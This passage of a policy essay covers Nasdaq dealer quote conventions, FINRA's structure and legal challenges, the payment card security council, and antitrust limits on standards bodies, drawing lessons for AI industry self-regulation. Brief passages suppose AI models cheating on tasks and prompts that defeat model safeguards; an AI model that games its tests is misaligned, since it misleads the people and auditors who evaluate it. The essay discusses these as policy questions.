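In 1971 the NASD launched Nasdaq, an electronic market where competing dealers, called market makers, displayed the prices at which they would buy and sell a share. The dealers earned the difference between the two prices, known as the spread. Share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

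In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) looked at 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths.

Suppose the best prices for a share are $20 for someone selling and $20⅛ for someone buying. A dealer who buys 1,000 shares from one customer and sells them to another earns $125. If no dealer will use an odd eighth, the next price above $20 is $20¼, and the dealer earns $250 on the same two trades, with the customers paying the extra $125.

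In an ordinary market, one dealer would offer $20⅛ and take the others' business. On Nasdaq, that offer attracted few new customers, because many brokers sent their orders to a favoured dealer, sometimes for a payment, and that dealer filled them at the best price anyone displayed, even if its own quote was worse. The offer also cut every other dealer's profit in half.

Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that this way of routing orders could explain the pattern without any collusion. It does explain why dealers had little reason to undercut one another, but not why those who tried received angry telephone calls. When the SEC investigated, its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and heard from traders who had made or received such calls. Senior traders had trained juniors to quote in quarters whenever the gap between a dealer's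 bid and ask prices was 75 cents or more. Some dealers refused to trade with anyone who broke the convention. About 78% of domestic stocks priced above $10 on Nasdaq's main list traded in quarters only.

The same dealers quoted differently on Instinet, a private trading system for dealers and large investors whose quotes the public could not see. There they used odd and even eighths about equally for the same shares, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

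In *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, Barclay (1997) followed 472 stocks that left Nasdaq for an exchange, to test whether those whose dealers had avoided odd eighths were simply more expensive to trade. Before the move, half the spread averaged 25 cents for those stocks and 11 cents for the rest. After it, spreads fell sharply in the first group but not in the second, which suggests that the stocks themselves did not cause the difference. Barclay was a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers, but the test is good and its result fits the taped calls.

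Publicity also changed prices faster than costs could plausibly have changed. Newspapers reported the Christie and Schultz study on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more, and spreads fell by nearly half. Press coverage may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on 24 May an NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads.

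The dealers could do all this without a secret pact. The Justice Department found no sign that all of them had ever made an express agreement, and the SEC's evidence was consistent with that finding.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the convention for at least four years, according to the SEC's 1996 report. In 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, pointing out that Nasdaq's spreads were wider and inviting the company to move. The NASD's trading committee discussed the letter in June 1990. One member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread would get calls asking why. The committee decided to leave the matter to the Security Traders Association of New York, a trade association whose newsletter had told traders the year before that breaking the convention was "clearly UNETHICAL".

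In a 1992 memo to top management, a senior NASD executive recommended protecting dealers who cut their spreads from harassment by other dealers. Management did not investigate. When the academic study appeared two years later, the NASD publicly denied the charge and paid for research to discredit it. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication of the research for $1,000.

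Most of the people who would have had to act were dealers or their colleagues. Member firms always held a majority on the NASD's board, and market makers dominated the most important committees. In each district, a committee of members decided whether staff could bring a case, judged the case, and ruled on who could join the NASD. A trader could therefore help decide whether to bring a case against a competitor or admit a new one.

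The NASD was strict with small firms whose customers used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade against market makers who were slow to update their prices. Market makers hated these firms. The NASD subjected the firms to special inspections, and its New York committees delayed applications from similar firms or attached conditions that were not in its rules. By contrast, from 1991 to 1994 it brought only six cases against the larger Wall Street firms for refusing to trade at the prices they had displayed. In 1995, once it knew the SEC was worried, it brought 13.

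The problem was worse because the NASD owned the market. The SEC thought the NASD had treated wide spreads mainly as a commercial problem, because they might drive companies to the New York exchange. The NASD tried to narrow them by persuasion and by a rule limiting their width, and did not ask whether its members were breaking the law.

Government oversight of an industry body is of little use if the agency does not investigate. The SEC had approved the NASD's rules throughout these years without uncovering the convention, and it opened its inquiry only after the study, several lawsuits and critical press reports. The SEC's report acknowledged that it shared the blame.

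In July 1996 the Justice Department (1996) settled an antitrust case with 24 dealer firms, which agreed to record up to 70 hours of their traders' calls a week and to let officials visit unannounced to listen. The department could not collect damages in such a case, but investors could. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Brokerages Agree to Pay $1 Billion to Settle Class-Action Suit* reported that 30 firms agreed in December 1997 to pay investors $1 billion.

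### Two subsidiaries, then a sale

In November 1994 the NASD asked a committee led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its structure, though not the conduct the SEC was investigating. The committee reported in September 1995 that the NASD had not clearly separated regulating dealers from overseeing a market. It recommended putting the two jobs in separate subsidiaries, with people from outside the industry holding at least half the seats on every board.

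In 1996, the NASD largely separated its regulation of dealers from the market it ran. One subsidiary, NASD Regulation, policed the dealers, and another ran Nasdaq. Each subsidiary's board had equal numbers of industry and outside directors, while the parent's board had an outside majority. The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, and obtained further changes. Committees of dealers lost their veto over prosecutions, and professional hearing officers took charge of disciplinary cases. The NASD promised to protect its staff from members' commercial interests and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. Industry members kept a majority on each hearing panel, on the grounds that they understood the trades in dispute.

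NASD separated its regulatory subsidiary more fully than API later separated its offshore safety centre, since the subsidiary had its own board. Even so, problems got past the regulator. In 2002 and 2003 Nasdaq paid NASD Regulation more than $138 million to act as its main regulator. But according to a later SEC report, as described by the Canadian trade newspaper Investment Executive, Nasdaq employees noticed suspicious trading by a member firm and did not tell NASD Regulation. Separate ownership alone would not have fixed this, because employees of an independent market could also fail to report suspicious trading.

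Separate ownership removed the motive to protect the market's business. Nasdaq applied to become an exchange in March 2001, and the SEC granted the application in January 2006 (*In the Matter of the Application of the Nasdaq Stock Market LLC*, 2006). The NASD began selling its shares in Nasdaq in 2000 and had disposed of the rest by the end of 2006, more than a decade after the Rudman report. In July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA.

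### FINRA's board, money and record

FINRA is a non-profit corporation that funds itself mainly through member fees, and public officials do not appoint its board. Under the by-laws adopted at the merger, governors from outside the industry outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms so that the largest cannot take them all. A firm cannot stop paying its fees in protest, as the accounting board's donors once could, without leaving the business.

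A separate trade association, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), does the lobbying and has its own board and dues. This separation is an important safeguard, but the NASD also had separate trade associations alongside it. Market makers used those associations to suggest rule changes to NASD staff, and the separation did not help much while some traders served on both an association's board and an NASD committee.

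FINRA's fines vary widely. In July 2026 the online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 over claims that it had not properly checked whether customers got good prices, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. Critics think such sums are too small. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement head, who said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it.

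The most specific criticism is that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors but labeled none in the first year, so investors received no warnings through the label that year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and brokers who had come from expelled firms. SLCG's clients may benefit from a low opinion of FINRA, and some of the 13 firms may have avoided the label by dismissing staff, which FINRA's rule allows when a firm is flagged for the first time.

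Brokers complain of the opposite problem. FINRA took four years to investigate and punish Frank Black and his North Carolina firm, with sanctions of just over $70,000. His first appeal to the SEC took another four years, and a partial rehearing and second appeal took two more, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026). The alliance opposes FINRA's powers, but by its own chronology, much of the delay occurred at the SEC, a government agency.

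FINRA has so far responded more fully to brokers' complaints than to investors'. It defends its powers in court, but in July 2026 it appeared open to outside recommendations for changing how it handles cases. Experts told Law360 in *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* that the changes could give firms more information, more chances to defend themselves early and easier credit for cooperating. The changes may be fair, but they do not address the complaint that fines are too low.

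### Can a private body punish people?

FINRA's opponents argue that it cannot be both private and this powerful. If it is private, they say, it conflicts with the private nondelegation doctrine. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that this doctrine lets a private body exercise government authority only if an accountable agency keeps the final power to approve, reject or change what it does. If FINRA is part of the government, the Constitution limits how its officers are appointed and removed, and the people it fines may have a right to a jury.

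In FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026), a hearing officer set out one Supreme Court test for whether a corporation is part of the government. The government must have created the corporation by a special law to serve the government's own aims, and must keep permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. FINRA meets neither condition, because dealers founded its predecessor and no government official chooses its governors. The PCAOB, the auditors' regulator, comes much closer. So if Congress tried to make FINRA more accountable by letting the SEC appoint its board, FINRA might also become a government body.

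The leading challenge came from Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA accused of taking more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of their funds. In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because the firm has to close at once and a later victory cannot undo the damage. One judge would have gone further. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* reports his objection that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or initial decisions.

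The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that no expulsion takes effect without SEC review. In April 2026 a federal district judge, Beryl Howell, rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims and ruled that the eighth, on jury trials, had to go directly to an appeals court. Her main reason was that the SEC can change any FINRA rule and review any FINRA penalty. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, a lawyer for other brokers called this review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record FINRA compiled. Alpine planned to appeal.

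The jury question is the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not seek fines for fraud before its own in-house judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. Eric Smith, who owned a financial consulting company, made a similar argument against penalties that FINRA had imposed and the SEC had upheld. He lost in the Sixth Circuit in 2026 because he had not raised the point with the SEC first. But a majority of the judges thought his right to a jury had probably been violated, according to *NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA* (2026), by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents him. The court refused a rehearing in July. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reported in October that a penalised broker had asked the Supreme Court to take up FINRA's power to impose fines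 in-house. Black's case is before the Fourth Circuit. FINRA's structure has survived, but its power to fine people without a jury is in real doubt.

### What a voluntary copy would lack

Any industry could copy FINRA's outside majority, its professional hearing officers and its lack of a market to protect. Several other features exist only because Congress wrote them into law:

- Brokers have to join and keep paying, and expulsion usually ends a firm's securities business.
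- The SEC can reject or rewrite the rules and overturn penalties. A voluntary body can ask officials for comments, but it cannot give an agency the legal duty to supervise it.
- The self-regulator must enforce its own rules. The SEC could censure the NASD for failing to do so, whereas no agency could censure the chemical manufacturers' association for never expelling anyone.
- Under the U.S. Code, the association has to be open to any registered broker, and its procedures for admission and discipline have to be fair. These duties gave the SEC grounds to object when the NASD's committees obstructed firms that the market makers disliked.

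According to Kahn, the SEC is also the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The AI bodies that some developers have proposed on FINRA's model would therefore need either SEC supervision or a new law to have such powers.

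## Payment cards: a standards council owned by competitors

Congress requires brokers to join FINRA. Card companies, not the government, require shops to follow the payment card security standard as a condition of using their networks. At a 2009 hearing, Michael Jones of the craft store chain Michaels said that a retailer like his could not survive without taking Visa (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

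Until 2006 each card company had its own security rules, so a shop that accepted several cards had to satisfy several sets. In September of that year American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council to replace these rules with one standard, as announced in the council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). The announcement called the council independent, though its five founders own it in equal shares.

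### Who writes, who checks and who punishes

The standard has 12 main requirements, which by 2009 contained more than 225 detailed ones. Its central rule forbids businesses from keeping the sensitive data from a card's magnetic stripe, which criminals need to make a counterfeit card. If a business stores card numbers, it must make them unreadable to a thief. Other requirements include installing software updates and monitoring the network for intruders.

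The council writes the standard and decides who may check compliance with it. It trains and examines employees of private security firms, known as qualified security assessors, and all five card companies accept its list of assessors. Small merchants can certify their own compliance. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016), which enforces American consumer protection law, businesses that handle more than a million card transactions a year need an outside audit. The merchant picks an assessor from the list and pays for the audit.

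The council cannot fine anyone and has no contracts with merchants. Each card company runs its own enforcement, mostly through the banks that process merchants' payments. Visa offered $20 million in rewards to large merchants that complied, threatened fines against those that did not, and let banks pay lower fees on transactions from compliant merchants. By 2009 about 90% of large American merchants had passed an assessment, a much better response than most voluntary codes get. The card companies achieved this without a regulator's backing because merchants could not do without card payments, which the companies controlled.

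### Why rivals agreed and what they kept

A thief who breaks into a shop's computers can steal data from every brand of card at once. Visa told the House Committee on Homeland Security that breaches damage trust in electronic payments generally, a milder version of the nuclear utilities' belief that they were hostages of each other. Merchants were also complaining about the duplicate rules. The card companies gave up little by agreeing on shared rules, since they compete for banks and cardholders and probably win few of either with better rules for how shops store data.

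Agreement was also easier because other businesses would do most of the work of complying. Visa says it follows the standard too and that an outside assessor checks it every year. But the largest merchants were spending up to $18 million a year on compliance, according to the hearing's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke. AI developers who write a standard for their own models would bear the cost themselves, so they may find it harder to agree on a strict one. The card companies are more like developers writing security rules for the businesses that build products on their models.

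The founders kept control of fines, the rules on who pays for fraud, and the design of the card. Antitrust law gives competitors a good reason not to set penalties and prices together, and the council said its members avoided discussing anything related to pricing. But this division of responsibilities prevented the council from considering some of the most useful changes.

One was to make stolen card data less valuable. In 2009 most American cards still relied on a magnetic stripe and a signature. Britain had moved to cards with a chip and PIN, and one measure of its losses fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But thieves then used copies of British cards in countries without the technology, so counterfeit fraud against British customers rose again in 2007. When Clarke asked why the council did not require PINs for credit cards, it replied that it only set standards for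 protecting data within the existing payment system. The card companies that owned the council could have changed that system.

### The merchants' objection

Merchants said the card companies were using the standard to move the cost of a weak payment system onto businesses that had no vote. Their best example was the storage of card numbers. When customers dispute a charge, their bank asks the shop for proof of the sale, and many shops kept card numbers so they could find the receipt. In 2007 the National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade association, proposed that shops keep only an authorisation code, which would be worthless to a thief. It said the card industry dismissed the idea without addressing its merits.

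The council told the committee that it had no role in disputed charges. Visa said it did not require merchants to store full card numbers and suggested that they work something out with their banks. Jones answered that the bank identified a sale by its card number in its requests, so a shop that had not kept the number could not find the receipt in time and would lose the money. Because the work was divided among the council, the card companies and the banks, nobody was clearly responsible for fixing this.

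The council's main defence was that it consulted widely. By 2009 more than 500 "participating organisations", including merchants, banks and technology companies, could comment on drafts. They elected two-thirds of a 21-seat Board of Advisors, and the rest were appointed to balance regions and industries. Members included Wal-Mart and British Airways. The council did better on this point than the Frontier Model Forum, which promised an advisory board for years without producing one. The consultation had some effect. After investigators traced several breaches to insecure wireless networks, the council discussed the problem with participants and changed the standard.

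According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *About Us*, the Board of Advisors "provides input", but an executive committee of founders and "strategic members" sets policy. Clarke said that in 2009 any update needed unanimous consent, which would let any one card company block a stricter rule.

Giving merchants more votes would not necessarily have made the standard stricter. It required companies to encrypt, or scramble, card data sent over the internet but not over their private networks, and thieves captured data on such a network at the payment processor Heartland in 2008. Jones said Michaels had been asking for three years to send its bank encrypted data. But none of the more than 350 organisations that commented in 2007 had asked the council to require encryption throughout, and participating merchants had warned that encrypting their internal networks could be prohibitively expensive.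 The council also said that Michaels had never joined or raised the matter with it. Many of the businesses without a vote therefore seem to have wanted the weaker rule on encryption.

In May 2016 the retailers asked the FTC to investigate the council, arguing that it "fails to meet any of the principles" the government had adopted for voluntary standards bodies (Fortune, 2016). They wanted the agency to stop treating the standard as a benchmark and to work with bodies such as ANSI instead. The council's general manager said he "strongly disagrees with the unfounded assertions" (The Green Sheet, *Retailers challenge PCI, seek federal intervention*, 2016). The retailers had a financial interest in rules that cost less to follow, but they were right that the standard was hardly voluntary for a shop that had to take cards.

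### How many businesses comply

Verizon, whose security arm is one of the assessors, has published the longest series of figures on compliance. An early report found that 22% of the organisations it assessed met every requirement (Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low*). At interim checks, the share was 48.4% in 2015 and 55.4% in 2016 (Information Security Buzz). It then fell for three years in a row, to 27.9% in 2019 (Security Management's *Payment Problems*). Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* found that only about half of the organisations surveyed could keep up regular testing of their networks and applications.

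These figures and Visa's 90% measure different things. Visa counted large American merchants that had passed their yearly assessment, while Verizon's interim checks covered a wider range of businesses between assessments. Many businesses probably comply in time for the assessment and then lapse. The organisations Verizon assesses also change from year to year, which may explain part of the fall after 2016.

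### Certified, then robbed

Several businesses suffered large thefts soon after passing their security assessments. The assessor Trustwave approved Heartland in April 2008. Thieves began stealing from Heartland around June and took nearly 130 million records, according to the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014). Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate that Trustwave had also certified the retailer on 20 September 2013. Intruders got in on 12 November and stole the details of 40 million cards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put Target's costs a year later at $248 million before insurance.

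The council's director, Bob Russo, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the council had never found a breached business "to have been in full compliance" at the time of the breach. He said an assessment showed compliance only at one moment, while security required a business to comply at all times. A business could pass on Monday and break the rules on Tuesday by installing untested software.

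Verizon's investigations found the same pattern. None of the breached businesses had been compliant, whereas about half should have been if half of all businesses comply at any moment and compliance makes no difference. This is some evidence that the standard works, but investigators look much harder after a theft than assessors do before one, and with more than 225 requirements they can nearly always find a lapse. The council kept no statistics on breaches and pointed instead to low rates of card fraud, which other security measures could also explain. Jones concluded that card data was safer than before the standard, but probably would have been without it.

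The Target breach fits the snapshot explanation fairly well. The company's systems detected the intruders, but its security staff did nothing until law enforcement contacted the company a month later. A better audit in September might not have changed that.

The explanation does not work for Hannaford, a grocery chain. On 27 February 2008 Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certificate the next day, while the theft continued. If the council was right that no breached business had been compliant, Hannaford was already breaking the rules when its assessor passed it.

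Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, also said the assessment itself was flawed because Trustwave's assessors had missed one of Heartland's data centres entirely. Carr had an obvious reason to blame the assessor, though he conceded that even a proper assessment would not have stopped the thieves.

### Assessors paid by the businesses they assess

A merchant needs a certificate this year, but a theft may never happen, and banks would bear part of the loss if it did. The merchant therefore has a reason to hire an assessor who will pass it quickly and cheaply. Payment processors face similar pressure. Forrester's *Beyond the Heartland Incident* argued that merchants choose the cheapest processor that can show a certificate, so the processor gains by doing the minimum needed to pass. Assessors know that a client who fails can hire another assessor next year.

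Industry veterans told the Star Tribune that Trustwave sold cheap audits in the hope of selling clients more profitable security services. A former assessor said he completed about one assessment a week, and that an employee on $100,000 could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by producing as many reports as possible. Trustwave declined to comment. The newspaper counted at least six clients besides Target that had suffered breaches after a clean review. But Trustwave had done thousands of audits, and any assessor that size would have some clients breached even if its audits were sound. Outsiders could not compare its record with its rivals' because Visa and MasterCard kept the list of merchants and their assessors secret.

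The usual penalties for bad work were also weak. Most contracts limited an assessor's liability. The council had begun checking assessors' reports in 2008, mainly to confirm that the assessors had completed and documented every test. These checks could catch an incomplete report, but not necessarily a data centre that the assessor never knew about. The council could put a poor assessor on a public list for remediation. Trustwave was not on that list in 2014, and the council would not disclose whether anyone had complained.

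In March 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessors, including Verizon and PricewaterhouseCoopers but not Trustwave, to explain how they conducted assessments. It asked what share of clients passed and how much money assessments brought in (Alston & Bird's *FTC Announces Study of PCI DSS Assessment Companies*). It also asked whether clients influenced the scope of an assessment, the drafting of the report, or the decision to accept a substitute for a required safeguard (Ropes & Gray's *FTC Launches Study of Assessment Process for Payment Card Industry Data Security* (2016)). The FTC did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, but its questions covered the points at which a paying client could weaken an audit without asking the assessor to lie.

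An AI developer that hires its own external auditor could do the same by choosing which models the auditor sees, or by persuading the auditor that a cheaper safeguard is as good as the required one. The nuclear utilities reduced this problem by paying dues to INPO, which sends its own team to each plant. The card companies had enough power over merchants to try a similar arrangement, in which the council would assign assessors and pay them from a common fee. That would have stopped merchants from shopping around for a lenient assessor, but would not have made assessments cheaper. Julie Conroy, a payments analyst, told the Star Tribune that a comprehensive audit of a company as complex as Target would take too much time and money.

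## Competitors on standards committees and antitrust law

The payment card companies kept prices out of their standards council because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. It does let them write standards together, within limits. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1980s settled many of those limits. In both, a company had used a safety code against a rival.

### The boiler letter

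A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the American market for these cutoffs when a small competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer, from McDonnell & Miller.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit, wrote the boiler code, and 46 states had adopted parts of it. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rules on cutoffs. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff could have a time delay. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff passed it to the chairman, who could answer without consulting the rest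 of the subcommittee. He replied that a delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level.

The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code. After Hydrolevel complained in 1972, the subcommittee confirmed the reply's intent. James chaired the subcommittee by then but did not take part in that decision.

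Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's owner settled for $750,000 and the insurer for $75,000, but ASME went to trial. The jury set damages at $3.3 million, which antitrust law requires courts to triple. The appeals court upheld ASME's liability but thought the damages were excessive and ordered a new trial on the amount.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against ASME, which had argued that it neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority held that a standards body is liable for what its committee officers do when outsiders reasonably believe they speak for it, which the law calls apparent authority. The letter hurt Hydrolevel only because it carried ASME's reputation, and ASME was the organisation best placed to police its own volunteers. The dissenters thought it unfair to impose triple damages on a non-profit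 for a plot by people serving their own employers. They had a point, but without liability ASME would have had little reason to stop one official from answering for a whole committee.

### The packed meeting

The steel companies in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) did not bypass the committee. They outvoted it.

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Most conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires, was steel when Indian Head proposed that the 1981 code allow the plastic conduit it made. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority of the members at the association's annual meeting.

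Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its meeting and vote against the proposal. Allied alone brought 155, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them.

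A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages before tripling. Allied replied that it had been trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code, and the law protects companies that lobby governments, even for selfish reasons. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that a private association whose members compete in the market is not a legislature, and that nobody had elected or appointed Allied to make law. Allied could have argued the steel makers' safety case, that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, as hard as it liked, the majority said, but it could not fill the meeting with voters who shared its financial interest. The dissenters feared that the ruling would scare companies away from standards work, which needs their knowledge.

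### Procedures that make abuse harder

Office of Management and Budget Circular A-119, a federal policy, lists five features that a body writing voluntary consensus standards should have. Rules of this kind existed before the 1980s, but the two cases made it expensive for standards bodies to neglect them.

*Openness* means that anyone with a material interest can take part and see what is under discussion. Hydrolevel did not know that ASME was considering a question about its product.

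*Balance* means that no single interest dominates. The fire association opened voting at its meeting to anyone who paid the fee without ensuring balance, which allowed the steel companies to take it over.

*Due process* gives people affected by a decision notice of it, a chance to present evidence and a fair hearing. An *appeals process* lets them challenge the decision before people who did not make it. Hydrolevel's complaint instead went back to the subcommittee that had caused the problem.

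*Consensus* means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. The standards body must consider every objection and tell the objector what it decided and why. A four-vote majority in a packed hall would not qualify as consensus.

These procedures work better against a company that attacks a rival than against companies that all want a weak rule. If every developer on a committee prefers an easy test, nobody is excluded and nobody in the industry has a reason to sue. API's drilling standards went through an accredited process and still drew complaints that they were too low.

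### The 2004 Act and the firms it leaves out

After *Hydrolevel*, an honest standards body could face triple damages for a scheme it knew nothing about. Congress reduced this risk with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004.

The Act first guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying standards body under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Antitrust courts already judge most agreements this way, but they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se* and will not hear any justification for them. If the body also notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses. On a loss of $3.3 million, the body would owe $3.3 million instead of $9.9 million. A body that defeats a frivolous suit can recover its legal costs.

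The protection covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, and using it to check whether products conform. It does not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging commercial information that the standard does not require.

The Act's definition of a standards body expressly excludes the parties that take part in one, and its limit on damages also excludes any participant whose business stands to gain from the standard. This makes sense in light of *Hydrolevel*, where James's employer, not ASME, had the motive for the scheme carried out on ASME's letterhead. If Congress had limited the employer's liability too, it would have reduced the damages faced by the company most tempted to try such a scheme.

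A body run by three AI developers would probably not qualify under the Act, which requires the five features of the federal policy. If the three competitors held all the votes, the body would lack at least one of those features, balance. The developers could found a qualifying body if smaller rivals, customers and independent researchers held most of the votes, and if it published its drafts and heard appeals. Even then, the Act would not protect the three companies' own conduct. An order from the body to delay models would probably also fall outside the Act's protection, which covers writing a standard and checking conformity.

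An older part of the same law gives similar protection to joint research, so developers could register a shared testing project. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the existing protections only partial. The law generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the project, as an agreement to slow AI development would.

### What competitors may agree on

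Agreeing on a test method is usually safe under antitrust law. If three developers measure cheating by their models in the same way, each can still decide what to build and when to release it, and customers can compare the results, which tends to increase competition.

A common format for reporting incidents carries even less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about cyber threats, if they did it properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this reasoning extends to AI vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques. A report that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards need not mention prices, customers or launch plans.

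Mondaq places technical standards, release timing and spending on training closer to what antitrust law prohibits. The difficult part of a standard is the pass mark. If a standards body recommends that a model cheat on no more than 1% of tasks, and each developer decides for itself whether to delay release until its model meets that limit, the arrangement is fairly easy to defend. But if the developers promise one another not to release any model above 1%, they have agreed to hold back products, which antitrust lawyers call restricting output.

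When competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing a justification, because jointly supplying less lets them charge more. A joint pause on development has the same form. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides alone, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract among them carries the most risk. In a middle version, each developer signs separately with an outside auditor who can trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. He also points out that a plaintiff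 would use the terms that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties, to prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not work as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, and the court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main federal antitrust law. AI developers could reply that the danger they want to prevent falls on people who never bought the product and so cannot protect themselves by choosing another supplier. This argument is stronger than the engineers' was, but no court has accepted it.

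Agreements that shut out a rival are also risky. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association had refused its seal of approval to a burner, and member utilities allegedly would not supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the burner's maker sue. The alleged refusal to supply gas mattered more than the missing seal because it kept the burner off the market. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI and also rent out computing power, so an agreement among them not to rent it to any developer without a safety certificate would look very similar.

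Antitrust law creates a problem for any AI body modelled on FINRA. A standard has more force if companies must delay a model that fails, but an agreement among competitors to delay models is the kind that antitrust law treats most strictly. Stock exchanges avoided this problem through government supervision, but nobody has comparable power over frontier AI. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions, plainly a form of price-fixing, were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them.

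### The waiver dispute of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. Anthropic committed itself to the first, giving outside evaluators lasting access to its work. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination among companies would be "legally challenging". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as saying that the government need not join the talks but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

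Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

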